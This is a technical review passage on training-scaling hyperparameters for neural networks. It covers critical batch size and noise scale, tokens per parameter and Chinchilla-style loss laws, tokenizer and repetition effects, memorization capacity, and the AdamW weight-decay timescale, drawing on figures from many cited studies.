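The 2018 experiments predate the wide use of transformers. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements in 433 training runs and released the data. It covers 180 runs with image classifiers, 178 with GPT-style language models and 75 with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The language models had 22 million to 1 billion parameters, and each trained on 20 billion tokens. All had 12 layers and differed only in width, with muP adjusting their settings.

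At equal loss, the noise scale was nearly the same at every model size. The temperature effect appeared again. For one language model, learning rates 8 and 16 times the lowest changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. But when Aach and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each batch size, the noise scale followed almost the same path for batches from 131,000 to 2.1 million tokens. In some cases, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the path nearly unchanged, as the square-root rule predicts.

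The noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for classification and underestimate it for the language and diffusion models. This fits most of the 2018 results and suggests that the error depends on the type of task, so a correction learned on small models for one type of task might also work for larger models for that type. The evidence is limited because most settings had a single random seed and the runs did not vary in depth. The language models' learning rates also fell to a tenth of their peak by the end of each run, which would raise the noise scale even if nothing else changed.

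### Different thresholds

Researchers disagree about how much extra data makes a batch size "critical". McCandlish and colleagues set the threshold at 100% more than the minimum. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) allows only 20% more than a reference batch, chosen from the range where increasing the batch size needs almost no extra data. By the trade-off formula, 20% above the true minimum corresponds to one fifth of McCandlish's critical batch size.

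The gap is slightly smaller in practice because the reference batch uses a little more than the minimum. For their model with 302 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues fit the number of steps as 2,095 + 11.4 million/B, with B in sequences of 512 tokens. McCandlish's critical batch size is then 11.4 million/2,095 sequences, or about 2.8 million tokens. The 20% threshold gives about 710,000 tokens for the same runs.

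Even papers that compare the definitions can confuse them. Aach and colleagues mostly use the 20% threshold and report that the gap for classification largely closes under McCandlish's "50%" definition. But their formula allows 50% extra data. McCandlish's 50% refers to efficiency, which means 100% extra data. Under the trade-off formula, these two definitions give batch sizes that differ by a factor of two.

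The threshold has less effect on how the critical batch size grows with the number of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 10%, 20% and 50% extra data, the growth exponents were 0.48, 0.47 and 0.44 respectively.

### Loss or tokens

In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues modeled the critical batch size as a function of the loss alone. This agrees with the finding that networks of different sizes have similar noise scales at equal loss. Later studies of complete training runs suggest that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens instead. A large model reaches a given loss on fewer tokens than a small one, so its critical batch size at that loss should be smaller if tokens matter and the same if only loss matters.

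In most scaling studies, larger models also train on more tokens, which hides their separate effects on the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the two independently. At a fixed 3.07 billion tokens, an eightfold increase in model size, from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters, raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. At a fixed 302 million parameters, it grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.47, so ten times as many tokens meant a critical batch size about three times as large. The fit gives a critical batch size of roughly 500,000 tokens for a run on 3 billion tokens and 1.5 million for a run on 30 billion.

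In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. For each batch size, they trained models on several amounts of data, fitted a curve of final loss against tokens, and read off the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. They then used the trade-off formula to calculate the critical batch size. The results for all model sizes lay close to one power law when plotted against the minimum number of tokens, but each model size had its own line when they were plotted against loss. The power law's exponent was 0.46 when they fitted only the smaller runs and about 0.5 when they fitted all of them.

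The agreement is impressive because the two groups used different data, architectures, learning-rate schedules and thresholds. Theory supports part of it. Under muP, a network's behaviour approaches a limit as it widens, so beyond some width, further widening should not affect the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the critical batch size in linear regression can grow as a power of the amount of data. That exponent depends on the structure of the data and can be zero, so the value near 0.5, which was measured on text, may not hold for other data.

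For complete runs of language models, the evidence therefore supports tokens better than loss as a predictor of critical batch size. The two can predict similar values, which may explain why Aach and colleagues found similar noise scales and critical batch sizes across model sizes at equal loss. If a larger model needs half as many tokens to reach a given loss, an exponent of 0.47 makes its critical batch size only 28% smaller, which is easy to miss in measurements that agree only roughly. Comparing models that differ much more in size at the same loss would better distinguish the two views.

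### Growth during a run

A single critical batch size for a complete run averages over stages with very different noise. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at several points in the training of the open OLMo models. From each checkpoint they started several copies with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule, and trained each copy on 2 billion more tokens. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches.

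The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, which again suggests that model size matters little. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with a power law for complete runs. If the critical batch size at each moment grew as the square root of the tokens so far, its average over a run would also grow as the square root of the run's length, but with a plateau the average would eventually level off too. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their measurements can explain the power law.

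The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low in these models, and in the larger one it did not follow the same trend. This is a serious failure for a measure that OpenAI reported using when it trained GPT-3. Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in definition. Aach and colleagues point out that testing whether the loss recovers comes closer to finding the largest batch that does no lasting harm than to finding the batch at which training needs twice as much data. In their own language models, the simple noise scale was also too low, but by much less.

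The growth suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it later, which Merrill and colleagues call batch size warmup. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the batch after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. In a final stage of 50 billion tokens, the learning rate fell to zero. They compared this run with two that used a fixed batch size:

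| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final loss | Loss on correct answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | none | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

Batch warmup saved 43% of the steps and ended with a slightly lower training loss than the small fixed batch. But the large fixed batch saved 75% and its loss was only 0.002 worse than the small one's, so most of the saving comes from using larger batches rather than from changing the batch size during training. This fits the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, which predicted only about a 4% gain from adapting the batch size in their house-number classifier, although the gain they measured was sometimes larger. The small batch does best throughout the last column (in bits per byte of text). With one run per setting, these differences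 may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to judge a batch size by training loss alone.

### The best batch size

According to the trade-off formula, smaller batches always use data at least as efficiently, so a developer with unlimited time should train on one example per step. Experiments contradict this. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on a fixed number of tokens and tuned the weight decay for each batch size:

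| Batch size (sequences) | 63 | 126 | 252 | 504 | 1,008 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.579 | 2.565 | 2.563 | 2.570 | 2.592 | 2.637 | 2.733 |

The best batch was 252 sequences, and one a quarter as large ended 0.016 higher. With the standard weight decay, the difference was 0.032, so half of that disadvantage came from a weight decay that did not suit small batches. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that small batches did much better when Adam averaged its squared gradients over more steps. After they tuned this averaging, data efficiency was nearly constant from 64 to about 1,000 sequences. Better tuning might shrink the remaining disadvantage, but nobody has shown that it would vanish.

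Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, builds a best batch size into a scaling law with three terms, one each for parameters, batch size and steps:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/T^γ

For a fixed number of tokens, a smaller batch allows more steps, which reduces the last term but increases the one before it. Setting T to D/B and minimizing the loss gives a best batch size proportional to D^(γ/(β + γ)). Fitted to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps, the law gives a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, or about 450,000 tokens for a run on 20 billion. The fit also uses runs with poor batch sizes. With only two batch sizes for each combination of model size and tokens, or 28% of the runs, its exponent was still 0.555, while the exponent of a power law fitted directly to the best batch size in each combination fell from 0.468 to 0.210.

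The best batch size in this law does not depend on model size, but this follows from the form of the equation, so it isn't independent evidence for the token view. The law's fitted E is also close to zero, which is an obvious flaw because it would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. Schaipp therefore trusts the law more for choosing the best batch size than for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

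The exponent for the best batch size is less certain than the one for the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues estimate it at about 0.38. For a run 100 times as long, their exponent gives a best batch size about 6 times as large, while Schaipp's gives one nearly 14 times as large. An error of this size can matter, but the loss is fairly flat near the best batch size. In Schaipp's fits, the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of the compute span roughly a factor of four.

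### Matching the ratio in a larger model

Suppose a developer trains a small model on 2 billion tokens with a batch of 250,000 tokens, and wants a run on 200 billion tokens to have the same ratio of batch size to critical batch size. If critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, the batch must grow 8.7-fold, to about 2.2 million tokens. The number of steps still rises from 8,000 to about 92,000, so any learning-rate rule that depends on run length still applies.

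Two runs with the same ratio use the same multiple of their minimum data if the trade-off formula holds for both. This makes the ratio a good guide to efficiency for models that share an architecture, optimizer, type of data and learning-rate schedule. If any of these differ, the critical batch size has to be measured again. The noise scale takes less compute to measure, but it can substitute for the critical batch size only if its error has already been checked on similar models at a well-tuned learning rate.

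Models matched on another quantity, such as tokens per parameter, may not be comparable if this ratio differs. Two models may both train on 20 tokens per parameter, one with a very small batch and the other at its critical batch size. By the formula, the second needs twice as much data to reach the same loss, so its final loss is about what it would have reached with a small batch and 10 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues therefore advise developers who need very large batches to plan for more than 20 tokens per parameter.

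## Tokens per parameter

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from experiments at DeepMind on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Developers now use D/N, the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters, as a quick description of almost any training run. Both numbers are counts and already dimensionless, so dimensional analysis gives no reason to prefer their ratio over other combinations. The justification comes instead from an empirical law for the loss, and it holds only if the law's fitted exponents for D and N are equal.

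### The best use of a fixed amount of compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss as

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The size term, a/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, b/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

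Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is about 6ND. If C is fixed, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on 1% fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by about α percent and the data term grows by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × size term = β × data term

Writing out the terms gives D^β/N^α = βb/(αa), which fixes the best number of tokens for each model size.

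The answer depends heavily on the fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit of this law implies about 70 tokens per parameter, yet they trained their model Chinchilla on 20, which agreed with two other methods they had used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the conflict to a fitting program that had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained

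loss = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2,085/D^0.3658

The two fits have almost the same α, but β is 0.285 in the original and 0.366 in the refit. Their best ratios are close for small models and far apart for large ones:

| Parameters | Best tokens per parameter, original fit | Best tokens per parameter, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 23 |
| 70 billion | 66 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 109 | 16 |

The other two methods did not need the formula. In one, Hoffmann and colleagues took the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute. In the other, they chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. With both methods, they found that the best N and the best D grow roughly as the square root of compute, so D/N stays about constant.

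Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best N grows much faster, as compute to the power 0.73. They used the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model. A model's loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point, so their method made short training runs look worse than they were.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. The refitted law gives these values for the two models:

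| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla was better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher had too many parameters for its training data. It doesn't show that 20 tokens per parameter is better than 10 or 40, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

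### The balance between the two terms

The derivation suggests a better candidate for a dimensionless quantity than D/N, namely the data term divided by the size term:

balance = (b/a) × N^α/D^β

In the refit, the balance is 2.6 for Gopher and 0.92 for Chinchilla, and the best value is α/β, or 0.95. Dividing the whole law by the size term gives

(loss − E)/(size term) = 1 + balance

So if two models have the same balance, the ratio of the loss that training can remove to the size term is the same for both. This is similarity in the sense used in physics, with the size term as each model's natural scale of loss.

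Keeping the balance fixed means increasing D in proportion to N^(α/β), which keeps D/N fixed only if α and β are equal. If they differ, the right group is D/N^(α/β), a ratio of unequal powers. This is a case of incomplete similarity, like the friction in Nikuradse's rough pipes.

For ordinary text, the exponents α and β differ little. In the refit, α/β is 0.95, so the best D/N falls by 29% when N grows a thousandfold. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so the two may well be equal.

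The exponents α and β are very unequal in models of molecules. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 300 models of up to 650 million parameters on molecules written as strings of characters in five notations. Across the notations, α ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 and β from 0.20 to 0.52. With these exponents, ten times as much compute lowers the best D/N by a factor of between five and nine, and nearly all the extra compute should go into a larger model. The exact allocation is doubtful, because when α is 0.02, a tenfold increase in N shrinks the size term by only about 4%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. Even so, a rule of 20 tokens per parameter has no basis in this setting.

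### When size and data interact

In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, doubling the data removes the same amount of loss from a small model as from a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against the Farseer dataset, which contains 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that larger models gained more from extra data. Their proposed law has one more exponent, k:

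loss = E + (a/N^α + b/D^β)^k

The old law is the special case of the new one in which k = 1. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on a second set of runs, trained for the study. On Farseer, the new law reduced the average error in predicting models larger than any in the fit from 1.48% to 0.47%. For the runs furthest beyond the fitted range, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on the second set but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on Farseer. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, k was 0.77 and the new law was about as accurate as the old one.

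The new exponent does not change the condition for the best split. The split that minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes its k-th power, so at the best split α times the first term still equals β times the second. The exponent does change the fitted values of a, b, α and β. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the old law fitted to Farseer gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. The Skaling law gives 20 to 40, as do estimates that Videau and colleagues made from the slopes of the measured losses without assuming either law.

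A tenfold difference in the recommended ratio would matter a great deal to anyone planning a large run, but the largest run in the Farseer grid used only 4.1 × 10²¹ operations. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10²⁵ operations as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but it is nearly 5,000 times the compute of that run. In their second dataset, α is larger than β, so the best ratio rises with compute instead of falling. They conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture.

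Liu and Gore take the opposite view, that the exponents are universal and only the coefficients vary. They expect the data term to fall as D^(−1/3) because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which makes learning slow down in a particular way once predictions become confident. Their width and depth terms together make up the size term, which falls as N^(−1/3) because both dimensions grow as the cube root of N at a fixed shape. With equal exponents the best ratio is the same at every size:

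best D/N = (b/a)³

The two terms are then equal at the optimum. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 fit this well. But the best D/N depends on the cube of b/a, so a 10% change in b/a changes it by 33%. Universal exponents would therefore not make 20 a universal ratio. In Liu and Gore's own fits, the best ratio differs between model families, although with large uncertainties.

Two analyses of the Farseer runs disagree about whether the best D/N is constant. Liu and Gore find that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, which means a constant D/N. Videau and colleagues' slope estimates imply that the best D/N falls by a factor of about three over the range of the data. The optimum is hard to locate because the loss hardly changes near it. In the refitted law, halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would raise D/N from 20 to 80 but increase the loss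 by only about 0.005.

The answer can therefore depend on choices in the analysis. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that changing the formula, training setup or fitting procedure can significantly change the conclusions. Videau and colleagues add that poorly tuned learning rates or batch sizes could make model size and data seem to interact less than they do, or shift the best ratio.

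### Tokens and bytes

D/N also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer produces tokens that average 4.57 bytes of English, and a byte is roughly one letter. Measuring D in bytes instead of tokens would multiply D/N by 4.57 for the same runs. The balance would stay the same, because the fitted coefficient b would grow by a factor of 4.57^β and cancel the change in D.

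Switching to a different tokenizer before training changes the run, since the model then processes the same text in fewer or more steps. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. They trained 988 models that group bytes into longer units internally, starting a new unit where the next byte is hard to predict. By changing the difficulty threshold, they could set the average unit length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the vocabulary. They also trained 320 models with conventional tokenizers. The models had 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and the compute budgets ranged from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ operations.

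At 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio was close to 60 bytes per parameter at every length of token. The corresponding number of tokens per parameter varies sixfold:

| Type of token | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 1 | 60 |
| Llama 3 tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, with tokens that can span several words | 6.16 | 9.7 |

Longer tokens reduce the computation needed per byte. If the average token doubles in length, a developer with a fixed compute budget can process twice as much text, use twice as many parameters, or do some of both. In these experiments, the best choice was to increase both by a factor of about 1.4, which halves the number of tokens per parameter and leaves bytes per parameter unchanged.

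The ratio of 13 for the Llama 3 tokenizer is lower than Chinchilla's 20. Limisiewicz and colleagues excluded embeddings from N, which raises their ratio, so the parameter count does not explain the gap. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every run, which may have shifted the optimum.

Their fit for the 988 models implies that the best number of bytes per parameter falls with compute, as C^(−0.05). That is an 11% drop for each tenfold increase in compute, which would take the ratio from 60 at 10²⁰ operations to about 34 at 10²⁵. The fit for conventional tokenizers shows no such fall, but its uncertainty is too large to rule one out.

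The best ratio of bytes to parameters also depends on how many bytes the text takes to express the same information. In one experiment, Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a meaningless byte after each real byte of English, which doubled the length of the text without adding any information. The best ratio rose from 62 to 91 bytes per parameter. It would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the information mattered. The best ratios for Russian and Hindi, which take at least twice as many bytes as English to express the same sentence, were about 96.

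### Which parameters and which tokens count

Kaplan and colleagues counted only parameters outside the embeddings, which is one reason their conclusions differed from Chinchilla's. Whether embeddings are counted matters most in small models. The smallest model in Videau and colleagues' grid has a width of 672 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one embedding table holds 86 million of its 134 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter in total, this model trains on 56 tokens per non-embedding parameter, while their largest model, with 4.9 billion parameters, trains on 22. If the two models have the same D/N under one definition, they therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 under the other.

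For a mixture-of-experts model, N can count all the parameters or only those that a given token uses. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. It therefore trained on about 15 tokens per parameter if N counts all the parameters, or about 480 if N counts only the active ones.

Compute depends on the active parameters, but how much knowledge a model can store seems to depend mostly on the total. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models with the same total, although they used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. The balance condition still holds within a family of models that all activate the same share of their parameters, because that share only multiplies the compute by a constant. However,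 the family needs its own fitted coefficients, and the ratio of 20 does not apply to it under either definition of N.

D has a similar problem, since a run can contain the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated their data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 10% of each run's tokens from repeated documents and varied how often each document appeared. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case was somewhat over 100 repeats, which gave the same loss as a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute. For a model a tenth as large, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats.

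Two runs can therefore have the same D/N and very different amounts of useful data. Repeating a whole dataset a few times does much less damage, and Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to about four passes do almost none. They tested only exact copies, so their results don't show how to count paraphrases or text written by another model.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on data quality as well as repetition. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at DeepSeek found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. A developer who filters a dataset more strictly may therefore need to re-estimate the ratio, even with the same architecture and tokenizer.

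### Why developers train for longer

Recent open models have trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 570 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
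| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |

The Chinchilla optimum minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. A trained model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves money for as long as people use it.

According to the refitted law, a model half Chinchilla's size can match its loss by training on more data. The size term for 35 billion parameters is 0.104, so the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053. That takes 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training then takes 30% more operations than Chinchilla's did, an extra 1.8 × 10²³. But the smaller model uses 70 billion operations per token when it runs, instead of 140 billion, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular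 service could process.

Extra data can make up for a smaller model only down to about 11 billion parameters. Below that, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, so no amount of data would bring the model's loss down to Chinchilla's. The figure is rough because the additive law is least accurate where size and data are most out of proportion.

A researcher who wants a small model to stand in for a heavily trained one has to decide what to match. Holding D/N fixed is the usual choice, partly because the ratio also affects the shape of the loss curve and the best weight decay. Holding the balance fixed is better founded, but the answer depends on the exponents. For a model with 100 million parameters to match Llama 3 8B, the different fits give:

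| Source of the exponents | α | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1,900 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2,300 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer data | 0.32 | 0.39 | 4,100 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own data | 0.73 | 0.63 | 940 |

The highest and lowest values differ by more than a factor of four, and all of them rely on extrapolation. The heavily trained group in Videau and colleagues' tests of Farseer covered 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, far below the ratios of current small models. The choice matters less when the two models are closer in size. If their sizes differed by a factor of four instead of 80, the highest and lowest values would differ by only about 60%.

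### Information divided by storage capacity

Measuring both the data and the model in bits would avoid the arbitrary choice of token. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a network can store by training it on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount memorized is the number of bits saved by using the trained model to compress the training data.

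As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks that stored each number in 16 bits and 3.83 for those that used 32, so doubling the precision raised the plateau by less than 10%. Individual networks ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter.

This suggests a dimensionless quantity:

information in the training data / (3.6 bits × N)

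Both parts of the ratio are measured in bits, so changing the tokenizer or adding a meaningless byte after every letter would not change it. Adding exact copies of documents would hardly change it either, because they contain no new information.

At a value of 1, the data exactly fill the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text and counted as memorized only what a larger reference model could not have predicted. The models memorized nearly all of the small datasets. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. Double descent, in which the loss on new text gets worse and then improves again as the dataset grows, began at the same point.

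As a rough estimate, if a good reference model has a loss of 2 nats per token, each token carries about 2.9 bits, and a model reaches capacity at about 1.2 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher stopped training close to this point. The data contain 16 times as much information as the model can hold at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 1,500 times as much for Llama 3 8B. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that for most modern language models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average passage was in the training data.

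The capacity ratio marks the point where a model can no longer memorize everything. It does not give the best split of compute, which still requires the coefficients and exponents of the loss law. For instance, Chinchilla's ratio of 16 has no special significance in Morris and colleagues' account.

The capacity of a parameter also varies more than a figure of 3.6 bits suggests. *Physics of Language Models* reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when a model sees each fact 1,000 times, about 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times, and 0.7 bits when the finished model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Many passages in a large training run appear only a few times, so 3.6 bits is closer to an upper limit than to what a model will store.

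In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given set of random facts, with extensive tuning and up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters outside the embeddings therefore grew far more slowly than the information they helped to store.

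But the embeddings have a row for every entity in the facts, and Basareh and colleagues count them separately. If the number of entities grows in proportion to the number of facts, the embedding table (entities times width) grows as the number of facts times its logarithm. The information grows at the same rate, because picking out one of n entities takes log₂ n bits. With embeddings included, the number of bits per parameter could therefore stay constant in these networks too, and whether capacity is proportional to N again depends on which parameters one counts.

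## Weight-decay timescale as a fraction of training

Two models with the same number of tokens per parameter can still differ in how much of their training history goes into the final weights. Under AdamW this depends on the learning rate and the weight decay together, because decay keeps shrinking the contribution of old updates. The weight-decay timescale is the share of a run over which AdamW in effect averages its updates:

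timescale = B / (learning rate × weight decay × D)

An experimenter can set this number exactly before training starts, which is not possible for the product of learning rate and curvature.

### Weights as a running average

At each step, AdamW changes a weight w as follows, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight-decay coefficient and u Adam's normalized gradient:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × u

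Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite this as an exponential moving average, in which each new value gets a fixed share and everything older shrinks to make room:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w + ηλ × (−u/λ)

The weight is then a running average of −u/λ. After k more steps, an update's contribution has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^k of its original size, or about e^(−kηλ). It falls to 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing this number by the D/B steps in a run gives the timescale as a fraction of training.

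For instance, a run with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1 has a memory of 5,000 steps. If the run lasts 20,000 steps, the timescale is 0.25. If a model about 3.16 times as wide trains for 100,000 steps, and its learning rate is cut in inverse proportion to width, to about 0.00063, then keeping the decay at 0.1 lengthens the memory to about 15,800 steps. The timescale still falls to about 0.16, because the run is five times as long. A decay of about 0.063 would restore the timescale to 0.25.

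The units of ηλ cancel too, because Adam's learning rate η has the units of the weights and the decay coefficient λ has the inverse units. Wang and Aitchison consider networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a positive constant. They prove that two runs of such a network compute the same function throughout training if they have the same ηλ at every step and the same ratio of learning rate to initial weight size. The theorem also requires rescaling the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. This agrees with Buckingham's count, since three settings that share one unit leave two dimensionless groups.

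Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge a formal flaw in the running-average view. The inputs to an ordinary moving average do not depend on the average, but each training update comes from a gradient at the current weights, so changing the decay also changes every later update. Bergsma and colleagues keep the view as a conceptual model because experiments support its predictions.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order it saw them. The loss is lowest for batches from a certain part of the run, and a longer weight-decay timescale generally moves that part earlier, as expected if older updates keep more of their weight.

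The learning rate usually falls during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues calculate the timescale from the peak learning rate. If two runs have the same timescale by this measure and the same schedule shape, each part of the data has the same weight in the final average, even if one run takes ten times as many steps.

### Constant or falling?

Wang and Aitchison expected the best timescale to stay the same as models and datasets grow. They trained two image classifiers for 100 passes over subsets of ImageNet that ranged from 80,000 to 1.28 million images. The best decay coefficient fell sharply as the dataset grew, but the best timescale was fairly stable. It was also stable across widths when they combined muP with independent weight decay, which keeps ηλ the same. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same timescale, measured in passes over the data, to transfer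 weight decay from small networks to larger ones.

Bergsma and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, mostly trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. When they changed only the batch size, the best timescale did stay constant, so the best decay grew in proportion to the batch. This held until the batch approached its critical size. But when they changed the model size and the amount of data, the best timescale followed a power law:

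best timescale = 1.084 × (D/N)^(−0.527)

| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best timescale | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

The paper's text gives 0.01 for 1,000 tokens per parameter, but the fitted formula gives 0.028. The fit is close (R² = 0.975), and refits on random subsets of the data mostly gave exponents between −0.51 and −0.53. The formula also agreed with four later runs that were not used to fit it. One of these runs trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model and took about 1,000 times as much compute as training the smallest model with a similar number of tokens per parameter.

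Wang and Aitchison had also trained a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, a half and all of one dataset, and found that the best timescale was more stable than the best weight decay. This hardly contradicts the power law, which predicts that the best timescale will halve over a fourfold range of data. They tried decay values a factor of two apart, so the whole effect would be one step on their grid. The image experiments are harder to reconcile with the law, because it would predict a fourfold drop over their sixteenfold range of data. The difference may arise because the image classifiers were trained on every picture 100 times, whereas the language models of Bergsma and colleagues were trained on their data once.

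Under the power law, the best timescale for a language model depends on its number of tokens per parameter, much as the friction factor in a smooth pipe depends on the Reynolds number. All four quantities are dimensionless. In the example above, the larger model has about ten times as many parameters at the same depth but, with the same batch size, only five times as many tokens, so it has about half as many tokens per parameter. If 0.25 was the best timescale for the small model, the law gives about 0.36 for the large one, which requires a weight decay of 0.044 instead of 0.063.

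With the exponent rounded to −1/2 and the coefficient to 1, the rule is that the memory should be about √(N × D) tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, that is 4.5 billion tokens. The coefficient has no deeper meaning, since counting bytes instead of tokens would change it. Bergsma and colleagues also did not derive the exponent from theory.

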